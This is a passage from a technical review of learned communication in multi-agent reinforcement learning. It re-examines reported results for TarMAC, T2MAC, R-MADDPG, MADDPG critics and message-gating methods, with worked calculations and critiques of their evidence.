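The traffic junction comes from Sukhbaatar and colleagues. Each collision lowers the reward by 10, and each car also incurs a penalty that grows with the time it has spent on the road. The easy map has one junction of two one-way roads and at most five cars. The hard map has four connected junctions of two-way roads and up to 20 cars. Success rates are again in percent:

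| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 84.9 ± 4.3 | 74.1 ± 3.9 |
| CommNet | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 78.9 ± 3.4 |
| TarMAC, one round | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 84.6 ± 3.2 |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 97.1 ± 1.6 |

More than two rounds brought no further gain.

The figures in the CommNet row equal 100 minus the failure rates that Sukhbaatar and colleagues published in 2016, and the errors match too, so Das and colleagues apparently copied them instead of training CommNet again. The hard-map figure is for a version in which cars average messages only from nearby cars. That network had 50 hidden units, compared with TarMAC's 128, and learned without a central critic. Its errors are standard deviations, which are larger than standard errors for the same runs. The 5.7-point gap between CommNet and one-round TarMAC could therefore come from any of these design differences or from chance.

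Das and colleagues also varied the length of the value vector on the hard map. Shortening it to a single number barely lowered the success rate, and a second round of communication helped far more than a longer vector. They suggest that one real number can be divided finely enough to express everything the cars need to communicate. A real number can still carry far more than one bit, though, and they shortened only the value. Each message also has a signature, which contains 16 numbers by default.

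The trained cars braked just before junctions and drew the most attention between junctions. The number of cars that received a weight above 0.1 rose with the number of cars on the road, with a rank correlation of 0.49. Das and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents adapt to the size of the team. However, the number of cars with a weight above 0.1 cannot exceed nine, because the weights sum to 1.

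### Indoor navigation

In House3D, a simulator of furnished homes, four agents had to find a fireplace using only first-person camera images. An episode counted as a success if all four finished within half a metre of it in 500 steps. Agents succeeded in 62.1 ± 5.3% of episodes without messages, 64.3 ± 2.3% when they averaged messages, and 68.9 ± 1.1% with TarMAC. The average number of steps fell from 186.5 without messages to 101.3 with averaging and 82.5 with TarMAC, so most of the time saved came from adding communication, even with simple averaging. Each message had only 48 numbers, while a camera image had more than 50,000 pixels.

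### Predators that may stay silent

To deal with the leak, Das and colleagues combined TarMAC with IC3Net, a system by Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar in which each agent uses a gate to decide whether to send a message. IC3Net averages the messages that pass the gates. The combined system replaces this average with attention and leaves the rest unchanged.

The test was a game in which predators with short sight search for a prey that does not move. Each predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey and gains 0.05 per step afterwards. The prey is also an agent and earns a reward until the first predator arrives, so it has a reason to keep its position to itself. These separate rewards take the game outside the Dec-POMDP. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, over three training runs:

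| | 3 agents, 5 × 5 grid | 5 agents, 10 × 10 grid | 10 agents, 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 9.1 ± 0.1 | 13.1 ± 0.01 | 76.5 ± 1.3 |
| IC3Net | 8.9 ± 0.02 | 13.0 ± 0.02 | 52.4 ± 3.4 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC, one round | 8.31 ± 0.06 | 12.74 ± 0.08 | 41.67 ± 5.82 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC, two rounds | 7.24 ± 0.08 | not tested | 35.57 ± 3.96 |

### Attention or extra rounds?

Several of these comparisons change only one thing, so they can separate the effect of attention from the effect of a second round. The next table combines the two published errors in each comparison into a standard error for the difference. A gain smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

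| Test | What changed | Improvement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES 50 × 50, same goal | Attention replaces averaging | 0.0 points | 2.2 |
| SHAPES 50 × 50, different goals | Attention replaces averaging | 3.4 points | 3.3 |
| House3D | Attention replaces averaging | 4.6 points | 2.5 |
| Predators, 3 agents | Attention replaces averaging | 0.59 steps | 0.06 |
| Predators, 5 agents | Attention replaces averaging | 0.26 steps | 0.08 |
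| Predators, 10 agents | Attention replaces averaging | 10.7 steps | 6.7 |
| Traffic, hard | Second round | 12.5 points | 3.6 |
| Predators, 3 agents | Second round | 1.07 steps | 0.10 |
| Predators, 10 agents | Second round | 6.1 steps | 7.0 |

Attention never made results worse, but it clearly helped only in the two smaller predator games, where it saved less than one step. The only gain that is both large and clear came from adding a second round of communication on the hard traffic map. Each average comes from three or five runs, so the standard errors are rough.

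The original tests never combined two rounds with plain averaging, so they don't show whether the second round needs attention to work. Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, compared five systems with one and two rounds on a traffic junction with five cars. The second round raised the final success rate of CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC and MAGIC, a later system that also uses attention. The gains were largest for CommNet and IC3Net, the two that average. GA-Comm, which also uses attention, reached about the same success rate with two rounds as with one, but sooner. On this task, a second round therefore helps even without attention. Attention adds little when there is only one round, with CommNet succeeding 74% of the time and TarMAC 76%.

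### Agents that cannot tell themselves apart

Like CommNet, TarMAC cannot produce different outputs for agents that share one neural network, occupy equivalent places in the communication graph and have identical observations. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022) prove this in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for agents modelled as points in a graph that pass information along its links. TarMAC fits this model, with every agent linked to every other and attention weights setting the strength of each link.

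Suppose two such agents must take opposite actions. Their signatures, queries and values are the same, so every weight is one half, and both receive the same combined message. Both then choose action 1 with the same probability p, so they pick different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. More rounds of communication do not help, because the agents remain identical after each one.

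Morris and colleagues consider two remedies, giving each agent a unique label or adding random numbers to its observation. They prove that with either one, the agents can divide any set of actions among themselves. They tried both on several systems, including TarMAC with four rounds of communication. Performance improved on tasks designed to require this ability, such as one in which four drones with the same view must split up to search a field. On more ordinary tasks, the additions sometimes slowed learning or led to worse policies, since the network has to learn to ignore the noise or cope with every way of assigning the labels.

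### Choosing links before sending

Later systems make part of the choice before the receiver weighs the messages, so some messages need not be sent. G2ANet, from 2020, first decides whether to keep each link, then assigns weights to those that remain. In MAGIC, a network called a scheduler builds a directed graph of who sends to whom, and attention weighs the messages sent along it. Niu, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming*, report that MAGIC earned about 10.5% more reward than earlier systems in their hardest test, a football simulation, and communicated 27.4% more efficiently on average. They also ran it on a team of physical robots.

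Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, added a network that predicts whether an agent needs its team-mates' messages. In their traffic test, they combined this network with TarMAC, and each car requests messages from either all the other cars or none. On the medium map, the combination communicated nearly 34% less than TarMAC alone, and both succeeded more than 97% of the time. On the hard map, the combination succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with 89.2% for TarMAC alone, 48.1% without messages and 40.5% for IC3Net.

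### A separate message for each team-mate

*T2MAC* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and composes a different message for each receiver. The message consists of evidence, one number for each of the receiver's possible actions, where a higher number means stronger support. This makes it closer to advice than to a report of what the sender has seen. The receiver combines it with its own evidence by a fixed rule, without trained weights.

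With K actions and evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for action k, let S be the sum of all eₖ + 1. The belief in action k is eₖ / S, and the remaining uncertainty is u = K / S. Suppose a car can brake or drive on, and its own evidence is 2 for braking and 0 for driving on. Then S is 4, its belief in braking is 0.5, and its uncertainty is 0.5. A team-mate sends evidence of 6 for braking, which means a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.25. The rule for combining them is

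bₖ = (bₖ b′ₖ + bₖ u′ + b′ₖ u) / (1 − C)

u = u u′ / (1 − C)

where the primes mark the team-mate's figures, the left-hand sides are the new values, and C adds up the products of beliefs in different actions. Here C is zero. The belief in braking rises to 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.875, and the uncertainty falls to 0.125.

This fall in uncertainty measures how useful the message is. During training, T2MAC marks a link as useful if the fall exceeds a threshold, and a selector network learns to predict these marks from the sender's own observations. When acting, the sender contacts only the agents whose links the selector predicts to be useful.

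The formula can never raise uncertainty, even when two agents contradict each other, so the selector rates confident messages highly whether or not they are correct. If the team-mate had sent its evidence of 6 for driving on, C would be 0.375, and the car would end up with a belief of 0.2 in braking, 0.6 in driving on and an uncertainty of only 0.2.

Sun and colleagues compared TarMAC and T2MAC on a set of StarCraft battles with QMIX, a learner that sends no messages. QMIX trains a value network for each agent and combines their outputs into an estimate for the team. TarMAC improved performance by 17.0% while using every link all the time. T2MAC improved it by 37.2% with 56% of the communication. Part of T2MAC's gain probably did not come from messages, since on the one map where Sun and colleagues tested this, its way of representing evidence also helped agents that did not communicate.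 TarMAC failed on the same map, which has a scout and ten attackers.

T2MAC's advantage over agents that don't communicate disappeared in Bae and colleagues' harder battles with random units. It won 61.7%, 48.2% and 35.1% of them for the three types of army, almost exactly as many as QMIX without messages. Sun and colleagues had chosen tasks in which agents need to communicate, and a method that does well on those tasks may not help where agents see enough on their own.

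### Extra goals for the messages

*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) proposes MARC, which keeps attention and gives the messages an additional training goal. A recurrent network predicts each agent's next observation from its previous observation and message. The prediction error is part of the training loss, which favours messages that help with the prediction.

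The justification for the training goal is a theorem that knowing the previous message as well as the previous observation never increases uncertainty about the next observation, which is true of any additional information. A message computed only from the previous observation would not reduce that uncertainty at all. The goal can help only because a MARC message also contains information from the agent's longer history and from team-mates.

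Zhang and colleagues chose a simpler goal, which is to make agents concentrate each message in a few entries. They treat the sizes of a message's entries as shares of a total and add the entropy of these shares to the loss. A message of (1, 1, 1, 1) has an entropy of 2 bits, while one of (4, 0, 0, 0) has none. This entropy does not measure how much information a message carries, since a single entry can take many values. Adding it to the loss still raised one-round TarMAC's success on the five-car junction from 76% to 96%, and CommNet's from 74% to 90%. This small change improved TarMAC by 20 points, far more than the two points that had separated it from CommNet.

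### Weighing messages that arrive late

TarMAC's attention compares a query with a signature and does not consider how old the message is. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, address channels in which a message may take several steps to arrive. Their system, CDCMA, scores each possible sender j for receiver i by

score = gain − λ × delay cost

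The gain is the critic's value estimate with the delayed message minus its estimate without any message. The delay cost measures how much the probabilities of the receiver's actions would change if the message were up to date. The number λ sets how cautious the receiver is. With λ = 1, a gain of 1.2 and a delay cost of 0.5 give a score of 0.7, and the receiver requests the message. If the delay cost were 1.5, the score would be −0.3, and the receiver would not request the message.

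Computing these quantities requires information available only in training, so a network learns to predict the score from what the receiver knows when acting. The sender adds a forecast of its future observations to its message to make up for the delay. When messages arrive, attention weights them by their content and by the score predicted when the receiver asked for them.

Gao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reward lost to delay, based on how much late messages change the receiver's choices. The bound is loose. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant difference of 0.02 in their measure, it allows a loss of 2,000, although the total discounted rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 200. The theorem supports penalising such changes but does not predict the size of the loss. In their navigation, predator-prey and StarCraft tests with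 random delays, CDCMA earned more on average than the communication systems they compared it with, and it remained competitive without delays.

### TarMAC in other groups' tests

TarMAC's reported scores vary widely between papers, even on the same task. On the easy traffic map, Das and colleagues report 99.9% with one round of communication, while Zhang and colleagues obtained 76% with the same grid, number of cars and arrival rate. Results for agents without messages also vary: on the hard map, they succeeded 74.1% of the time in Das and colleagues' tests and 48.1% in those of Ding and colleagues.

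Pina and colleagues tested TarMAC in a game where four agents must catch two moving prey on a seven-by-seven grid. Each catch takes at least two agents and earns the team 20 points. An agent that tries alone loses the team 2, 3 or 4 points, depending on the version. TarMAC earned a positive reward only with the smallest penalty. With the two larger penalties, MARC and CommNet succeeded, while TarMAC and the agents without messages failed. Communication was therefore useful in this game, so the task itself does not explain TarMAC's result.

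TarMAC may have scored poorly partly because of how the agents learned. Das and colleagues designed it for an actor-critic method that learns from fresh episodes, but Pina and colleagues attached it to QMIX, which reuses stored episodes and learns values instead of a policy. The weak score alone doesn't show whether the attention mechanism, the learning method or the match between them was at fault.

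## R-MADDPG: memory and a fixed number of messages

TarMAC's agents broadcast at every step and learn what to put in their messages. *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* (Wang, Everett and How, 2019), a workshop paper, fixes the content of every message and limits how many the team can send, so its agents learn only when to send one. Because an agent then hears from its team-mate only occasionally, its networks are also given a memory. The method extends MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method from 2017.

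### MADDPG

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives each agent i an actor μᵢ and a critic Qᵢ. The actor turns the agent's own observation oᵢ into an action. The critic takes in the observations **x** and actions **a** of all agents. With separate critics, the method also works for agents with different rewards, including opponents. For teams with a shared reward, Amato uses a single critic.

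The policy gradient described earlier makes a sampled action more or less probable. MADDPG's actor is deterministic and puts out one definite action, such as a force in some direction. The critic's slope then shows how to change it:

∇J = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) × ∂Qᵢ(**x**, **a**)/∂aᵢ ], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

Suppose agent 1 chooses the action a₁ = 1 and, given the other agents' actions, its critic's estimate is −(a₁ − 3)². The slope at a₁ = 1 is +4, so training moves the action up towards 3. The estimate has no slope with respect to a discrete message, so Lowe and colleagues replaced the choice between symbols with a smooth approximation.

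The critic learns by shrinking the squared gap between its estimate and the target

y = rᵢ + γ Q̄ᵢ(**x**′, **a**′), with aⱼ′ = μ̄ⱼ(oⱼ′)

The primes mark the next step, and the bars mark slowly changing copies of the networks, which keep the target from jumping with every update.

MADDPG trains on stored steps from earlier in training. Foerster and colleagues chose not to do this for RIAL and DIAL because team-mates' behaviour changes. MADDPG's critic avoids much of this problem because it takes in every agent's action. Given the state and all the actions, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on the agents' policies, so an old step is still a correct example of how the environment responds.

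In one of Lowe and colleagues' tests, a listener has to reach one of three coloured landmarks, and only the speaker, which cannot move, knows the right colour. After 25,000 training episodes, the MADDPG listener reached the right landmark 84.0% of the time. The listener trained with DDPG, the same method except that each critic sees only its own agent's observation and action, reached it 32.0% of the time, about the same as choosing at random. Four other standard methods achieved between 13.6% and 24.8%. Their listeners learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect the cause is the same deadlock that occurred with RIAL.

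In a second test, agents had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding and could see each other's positions. MADDPG had a smaller advantage there, with slightly shorter distances to the landmarks and about half as many collisions for two agents.

The actors in these tests had no memory and chose their actions from the latest observation alone.

### Three places for a memory

R-MADDPG's networks have three layers of 64 units. The middle one is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent layer that carries a list of numbers called the cell state from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues tried a memory in the actor, in the critic and in both. With both, the equations become

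∇J = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ, cᵢ) × ∂Qᵢ(**x**, **a**, kᵢ)/∂aᵢ ]

y = rᵢ + γ Q̄ᵢ(**x**′, **a**′, kᵢ′), with aⱼ′ = μ̄ⱼ(oⱼ′, cⱼ′)

Here c is an actor's cell state and k is a critic's. Leaving out k makes only the actor recurrent, leaving out c makes only the critic recurrent, and leaving out both gives MADDPG. The memory should let an agent keep track of the last message it received, when it last sent one, and how its choices use up the supply of messages.

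The replay buffer of past steps also holds the cell states from before and after each step, so training can start at any stored step without running the networks through the earlier part of the episode. But the networks keep changing, so a cell state that an actor produced 50,000 steps ago may stand for "teammate close to the goal" in the old network and for something else in the current one.

Ring's 2018 master's thesis, *Communication and Cooperation in Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had added recurrent critics to MADDPG a year earlier. It avoided this problem by storing whole episodes and replaying each from its first step, so that the current network rebuilds its own memory. Ring also trained the initial memory, which worked much better than starting each episode from zeros.

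### What the agents can send

In the experiments, two agents move on a plane towards a goal. Each observes seven numbers: two for its own position, two for the goal, two for the incoming message and one for the remaining message budget. At every step, each agent chooses whether to stay or move north, east, south or west, and whether to send a message. Its team-mate receives the agent's position if it sends a message and (−1, −1) otherwise.

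The receiver therefore only has to learn how to use a pair of coordinates. The agents never have to agree on a code, so they avoid the speaker's problem. A gate controls whether an agent sends a message. IC3Net already had a gate in 2018, but its messages were learned vectors and their number had no fixed limit.

The whole team shares one message budget, which starts at 1.0. If the team can send 20 messages, each one uses 0.05. Two agents acting for 100 steps have 200 opportunities to send, so 20 messages cover a tenth of them. Once the budget reaches zero, every message is blank. Sending a message does not lower the reward, but it leaves the team with one fewer to send later.

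Sending positions is a sensible choice in this task. The agents' pooled observations reveal the state, and every message uses the same amount of the budget. These conditions resemble those under which Goldman and Zilberstein proved that no language is better than the language of observations. However, their proof covers exchanges after which both agents know the full state, whereas in R-MADDPG only the receiver learns anything. An agent that needs its team-mate's position might do better to request it, but the fixed message does not allow this.

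### Results on the arrival task

The agents start at different distances from the goal and should reach it at the same time. With full observation, each always receives the other's position. With partial observation, it receives the position only when the other agent sends it, and the team has 20 messages per episode. Wang and colleagues trained each variant with four random seeds and reported these results as learning curves:

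| Memory in | Full observation | Partial observation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (MADDPG) | Learns the task | Fails even to approach the goal |
| Actor only | Learns the task | Fails even to approach the goal |
| Critic only | Learns the task | Learns the task |
| Both | Learns the task, but is slower to learn to arrive together | Learns the task, with steadier training |

The variant with both memories was then tested with different message budgets. With larger budgets, the team got better at arriving together and its results varied less between runs.

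They also gave MADDPG larger budgets, up to 200 messages. In the main text they write that its performance then closely matches that of R-MADDPG, but in the graph's caption that it is still worse, although R-MADDPG has only 20 messages. Both statements could be true if the curves come close without meeting. The difference matters because with 200 messages both agents could send at every step and so recreate full observation, where MADDPG did as well as the others. If MADDPG still falls short, the missing information is not the whole explanation. The agents may not have learned to send every time, or learning when to send may have made it harder to learn how to move.

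Wang and colleagues also show three example episodes with a budget of 50 messages. In the first, the agent closer to the goal hovers in place until the other catches up. In the second, the closer agent moves away from the goal for a while. In the third, the agents start close together, but one of them sends most of the messages and both take longer to arrive. These examples illustrate what the agents can do, but not how often they do it.

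### What the reward encourages

The reward in the paper is the sum of the agents' distances to the goal plus the difference between those distances. The printed formula has no minus sign, so agents that maximised it would move away from the goal. Wang and colleagues say the reward should bring the agents to the goal together, so they presumably trained with the negative of this formula.

Even with the sign corrected, the formula has a flaw. For two agents, the sum of two distances plus the difference between them is always twice the larger distance. Suppose one agent is 2 units from the goal and the other is 6 units away. The nearer agent can do any of the following without changing the team's reward:

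| The nearer agent | Sum of distances | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | 0 + 6 | 6 | −12 |
| Stays where it is | 2 + 6 | 4 | −12 |
| Retreats until it is equally far away | 6 + 6 | 0 | −12 |

Waiting therefore doesn't increase the reward. The best plan is for both agents to walk straight to the goal, and neither needs a message to do this, because each knows its own position and the goal's. This changes if the code gives the difference more weight, for example by counting each pair of agents twice. With double weight, the three rewards are −18, −16 and −12, so the nearer agent should wait or even retreat, and the agents would need to know each other's positions.

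The results for the variant with memory only in the critic suggest that the task requires little coordination. Its agents have no memory when they act. With 20 messages between them, they see each other's position at most a tenth of the time and a blank otherwise, so they have little basis for timing their arrival. They can still learn the task, perhaps because most of it is walking to the goal.

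MADDPG's failure with partial observation is just as puzzling, since its agents also see their own position and the goal. That is enough information to reach the goal, though not to time their arrival, so the problem must lie in training.

### Why would the critic need a memory?

The critic already receives both agents' observations, which include both positions, the goal and the remaining budget. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that a critic without memory cannot capture how a partially observable environment changes over time, so it leads the actor to a poor policy. On this view, memory matters more in the critic than in the actor.

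The later theory in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021), which deals with a single agent, gives a more precise reason. The state determines how the environment will behave, while the history determines how the agent will behave. A critic that receives only the state has no access to what the agent remembers, so it cannot predict what the agent will do next.

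Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this result to teams and illustrated it with the tiger problem. In their version, each sound is correct with probability 0.85 and opening a door ends the game. Both agents listen twice, and then each opens the door that its own sounds favour, choosing at random if they disagree. An agent opens the treasure door with probability 0.85, so the final decision is worth

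0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.175

Listening twice costs another 4 points, so at the start the plan is worth −16.175.

Now consider a critic that sees only where the tiger is. The tiger doesn't move while the agents listen, so this critic cannot tell whether they have listened once, twice or not at all. The agents listen in two out of every three steps, so the critic expects them to listen again with probability 2/3. Its value Q for listening must then satisfy

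Q = −2 + (2/3) × Q + (1/3) × (−12.175)

which gives −18.175, two points too low. The error can be much larger. If both agents have heard "left" twice, listening once more and then opening the right door together is worth about +17.9. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the 2 points for listening.) The critic's estimate is still −18.175.

An actor trained with such a critic receives gradients that are wrong on average, and more training data does not correct the error. Lyu and colleagues prove that a critic given both the state and the joint history avoids the problem.

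### How well the theory fits R-MADDPG

The theory may explain why the variant with only a recurrent actor fails. Suppose agent 1 is three units from the goal and agent 2 has been silent for two steps. Agent 1's next move may depend on whether it has stored an earlier message, and a critic without memory cannot distinguish the two cases. When the actor and critic are both recurrent, the critic meets the theory's recommendation because it receives the state and can store earlier messages.

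The theory does not explain why MADDPG itself failed. Its actors have no memory, so each one acts only on its latest observation. The critic receives all of those observations, so remembering earlier steps would not help it predict what the agents will do. Memory might help it infer something missing from the observations, such as the agents' speed, but that is also missing in the fully observed version, where MADDPG learned the task. Lyu and colleagues also say that a critic without history is not biased in the particle environments of the original MADDPG paper, on which the arrival task builds, because agents there can do well by reacting to what they currently see.

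Training MADDPG on the arrival task without a message channel could help narrow down the cause. If the agents then learned to walk to the goal, that would suggest that switching between positions and blanks had disrupted training.

Ring's experiments also cast doubt on the idea that a recurrent critic is generally the most important component. Ring used the speaker-listener task, a version of it in which both agents speak and move, and a task in which three agents must cover three landmarks without seeing each other. During training, each agent's critic received noisy versions of the other agents' actions or observations, so memory could help. With noisy actions, recurrent critics did as well as non-recurrent ones or significantly better. In some other settings they did worse, especially when the observations were noisy.

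The theorems also do not apply directly to R-MADDPG. They assume that actors sample actions from learned probabilities and train on fresh experience, and that critics are already accurate. R-MADDPG's actors are deterministic, are updated using the critic's gradient, and learn from old experience.

### What a central critic cannot do

Lyu and colleagues prove that a critic that sees everything gives the actors, on average, the same gradient as separate critics that each see only one agent's history. MADDPG's success on the speaker-listener task therefore may not mean that such a critic teaches agents to coordinate. They illustrate their result with a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The team earns 11 if both choose the first and 5 if both choose the third, but it loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second.

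While agent 2 still chooses at random, the first action earns agent 1 an average of (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3, and the third earns (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 ≈ +3.7. Agent 1 therefore learns to prefer the third action, and so does agent 2. A central critic assigns the correct value of 11 to the pair of first actions, but agent 1's update averages over agent 2's actions, so the gradient still favors the third action. In the experiments, teams with either kind of critic settled on the third action and earned 5.

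A central critic also makes the gradient noisier. Suppose one agent chooses cereal, and the team earns 3 if the other chooses milk and 0 if the other chooses vodka. If the other agent chooses at random, a critic that sees only the first agent's choice values cereal at 1.5, while a central critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the other's choice. Adding the state to the central critic's input can only increase this variance.

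These results assume accurate critics, which are hard to train. A critic given only one agent's history has to average over team-mates whose behaviour keeps changing. Lyu and colleagues conclude that this kind of critic has the best gradient in theory but is the hardest to train. This may be why MADDPG did much better than DDPG on the speaker-listener task, even though a central critic has no advantage when both kinds of critic are accurate.

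In most of their experiments the different critics performed about equally well, with some exceptions:

- In the tiger problem, the team with a central critic that saw both histories stopped listening and learned to open an agreed door at once, a plan worth −15. The team with separate critics did better.
- When two agents could push a box to a nearby target for 10 points or a distant one for 100, teams with history-based critics chose the nearby target. A critic that saw only the state got its team to the distant one, so its bias happened to help.
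- In several StarCraft battles, the state-only critic did best. Units there can see most of what affects their next move, so the history adds little.
- In a predator-prey game, the critic that saw both state and history did best, especially late in training.

Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic with both state and history as the default for an unfamiliar task.

### What later methods kept

According to Amato, MADDPG is no longer widely used, but many later methods have adopted its central critic. CleanMARL, a library of multi-agent learning code, includes versions of MADDPG with ordinary networks and with recurrent ones (LSTMs). Combining state and history has become common. QMIX uses the state when it combines its agents' history-based estimates, and MAPPO, a later actor-critic method, gives its critic both state and history.

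One reason to give the critic the environment's state is that the actor's memory is imperfect. Two histories can leave the actor with the same cell state even though they should lead to different beliefs about the world, and a critic that relies on that memory alone can't distinguish them. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) shows that giving the critic the state removes the resulting errors when the critic is a linear function of its inputs.

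R-MADDPG's critic needs its own recurrent layer to track the history. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) proposes a simpler critic that takes the state and the actor's memory as input. The actor's future choices depend on the past only through that memory, so the critic does not need the full history to predict them. R-MADDPG already stores the actors' cell states in its replay buffer and could pass them to the critic. But the 2026 result holds when the agent learns from experience gathered with its current policy, and R-MADDPG's stored cell states come from older versions of its actors.

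## Sending less: when to speak and how precisely

R-MADDPG limits the number of messages but fixes their content in advance. Other systems reduce communication while the agents are learning what to send. At each step, their agents decide whether to send a message, whom to send it to, or how many bits to use for it.

### What a step costs in bits

Suppose N agents send each other messages over separate links. Each message has d numbers with b bits each, and an agent sends only a fraction p of the time. One step then takes on average

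N × (N − 1) × p × d × b

bits. Neural networks commonly store a number in 32 bits, and several of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested exchange vectors of 128 numbers. The table uses these sizes for a team of ten. Its last column assumes a shared radio channel, where one transmission reaches everybody, so the factor N − 1 disappears for messages that are the same for all receivers.

| What the agents do | Bits per step, separate links | Bits per step, shared radio |
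|---|---|---|
| Broadcast at every step | 368,640 | 40,960 |
| Send a quarter of the time | 92,160 | 10,240 |
| Send a different message to each of three team-mates | 122,880 | 122,880 |
| Broadcast with 4 bits per number | 46,080 | 5,120 |
| Send a quarter of the time with 4 bits per number | 11,520 | 1,280 |

Gating reduces the number of messages and lower precision reduces the bits in each one, so their savings multiply. Choosing which agents to send to reduces traffic on separate links, but on a shared radio channel, an agent that sends three different messages uses three times as many bits as one that broadcasts a single message of the same length.

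### Why these decisions are hard to train

In DIAL, CommNet and TarMAC, gradients from the receiver train the sender, but a yes-or-no choice about whether to send blocks them. Suppose an agent sends whenever its gate's score is above 0.5. Raising the score from 0.62 to 0.63 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. At 0.5 the outcome jumps, and no gradient exists. Rounding a message also blocks the gradient, because 2.30 and 2.31 both become 2. Ordinary backpropagation therefore can't show whether the sender should have stayed silent or sent a different number.

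### Whether to send

IC3Net, which the TarMAC tests used as a component, has the best-known gate. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, compute what agent j receives as

cⱼ = C × [sum of gᵢhᵢ over all other agents i] / (J − 1)

Here hᵢ is a sender's internal state, gᵢ is its gate (1 for sending, 0 for silence), C is a learned matrix and J is the number of agents. Because no gradient passes through the gate's binary choice, the gate is treated as an extra action and trained with the policy gradient. This method uses the probability of the choice and needs no derivative of its consequences, but it gives a noisy training signal. Message content is still trained through ordinary gradients whenever the gate is open.

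IC3Net does not penalise sending. In the cooperative version of the predator game, the predators' gates stayed close to 1, as one would expect from Pynadath and Tambe's theorem about free messages. Singh and colleagues found that training was faster in such tasks with the gate fixed open, and they fixed it open for the traffic junction. IC3Net's lead over CommNet on the hard map, 72.4% against 50.2%, therefore cannot come from the gate. They attribute it to giving each car its own reward. The gates closed when predators competed, because a predator that had reached the prey would lose reward if others joined it. IC3Net thus learned to send fewer messages only in games that are not Dec-POMDPs.

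Jiang and Lu (2018) present ATOC in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*. Each agent has an attention unit that decides whether it needs to communicate, and a recurrent network then combines the messages. Jiang and Lu report better results than earlier methods in several cooperative tasks.

A fixed rule can also replace the learned gate, so the gate needs no gradient. *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) modifies IC3Net so that each agent also computes a "belief", a probability distribution over eight categories whose meaning emerges in training. Agent i sends to agent j only if their beliefs at the previous step differed by more than a set threshold.

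Under this rule, agent i has to know agent j's belief before it can decide whether to send, and j can supply that belief only by sending a message. With 32-bit numbers, sending the belief takes 256 bits per link at every step, a sixteenth of a full message of 128 numbers. The rule also keeps all agents silent at the first step, when their beliefs are identical, although Kaman writes that they all communicate then.

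On a ten-by-ten grid, IC3Net's success rate was 88.6%, compared with 84.7% to 87.4% for the fixed rule at four different thresholds. On a twenty-by-twenty grid, the fixed rule reached 42% with its best threshold, compared with IC3Net's 31%. The fixed rule's advantage on the larger grid is uncertain because its average episode was only 1.5 steps shorter, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, and Kaman chose the best of the four thresholds after seeing the results. IC3Net may also have been poorly trained here, since it needed 75 of the 80 available steps, compared with 52 in Singh and colleagues' own tests.

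### Whom to serve

A gate is a sender's decision, but the value of a message depends on what the receiver lacks. Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DCMAC*, let receivers indicate their needs in advance:

1. At regular intervals, each agent broadcasts a tiny message, a short summary of its history.
2. Every other agent estimates from this summary what the agent needs to know, which Huo and colleagues call its demand.
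3. Each agent compares its own history with every team-mate's demand and computes a weight for each, much as a TarMAC receiver compares its query with signatures.
4. It composes a separate message for each of the k team-mates with the highest weights, where k depends on the communication limit.
5. The receiver adds the messages to its own estimates of how good each action is.

For example, a receiver might value going left at 2 and going right at 1. A message of (−1, +2) changes these to 1 and 3, so the receiver goes right. If the message does not arrive, the receiver still has its own estimates.

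The training signal comes from a second policy that sees everyone's observations. The agents learn to match its value estimates, and the module that reads the tiny messages learns to match the demands that the second policy infers from a team-mate's full history. Training can therefore correct an agent's reading of a demand without waiting for the team's reward. However, choosing the top k is another yes-or-no decision, and the paper does not explain how training handles it. In the printed equations, gradients reach the content of the messages, but each message is multiplied by a link value fixed at 0 or 1, which passes no gradient back to the weights that chose the receivers.

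Huo and colleagues tested DCMAC on two StarCraft battles with communication limited to 95%, 90% and 85%. Its win rate hardly changed at 95%, fell slightly at 90% and dropped markedly at 85%. These savings are small compared with those of the other methods here. The limit also covers only the customised messages, not the tiny broadcasts that agents send as well. Huo and colleagues point out that their guidance policy still beat MAIC, a competing system, at 85%. But that policy sees all observations, so its win rate is weak evidence of what agents can do over a limited channel. In two simpler tasks with small observations, DCMAC did worse than MASIA, a system in which agents share their observations directly.

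### How many bits to use

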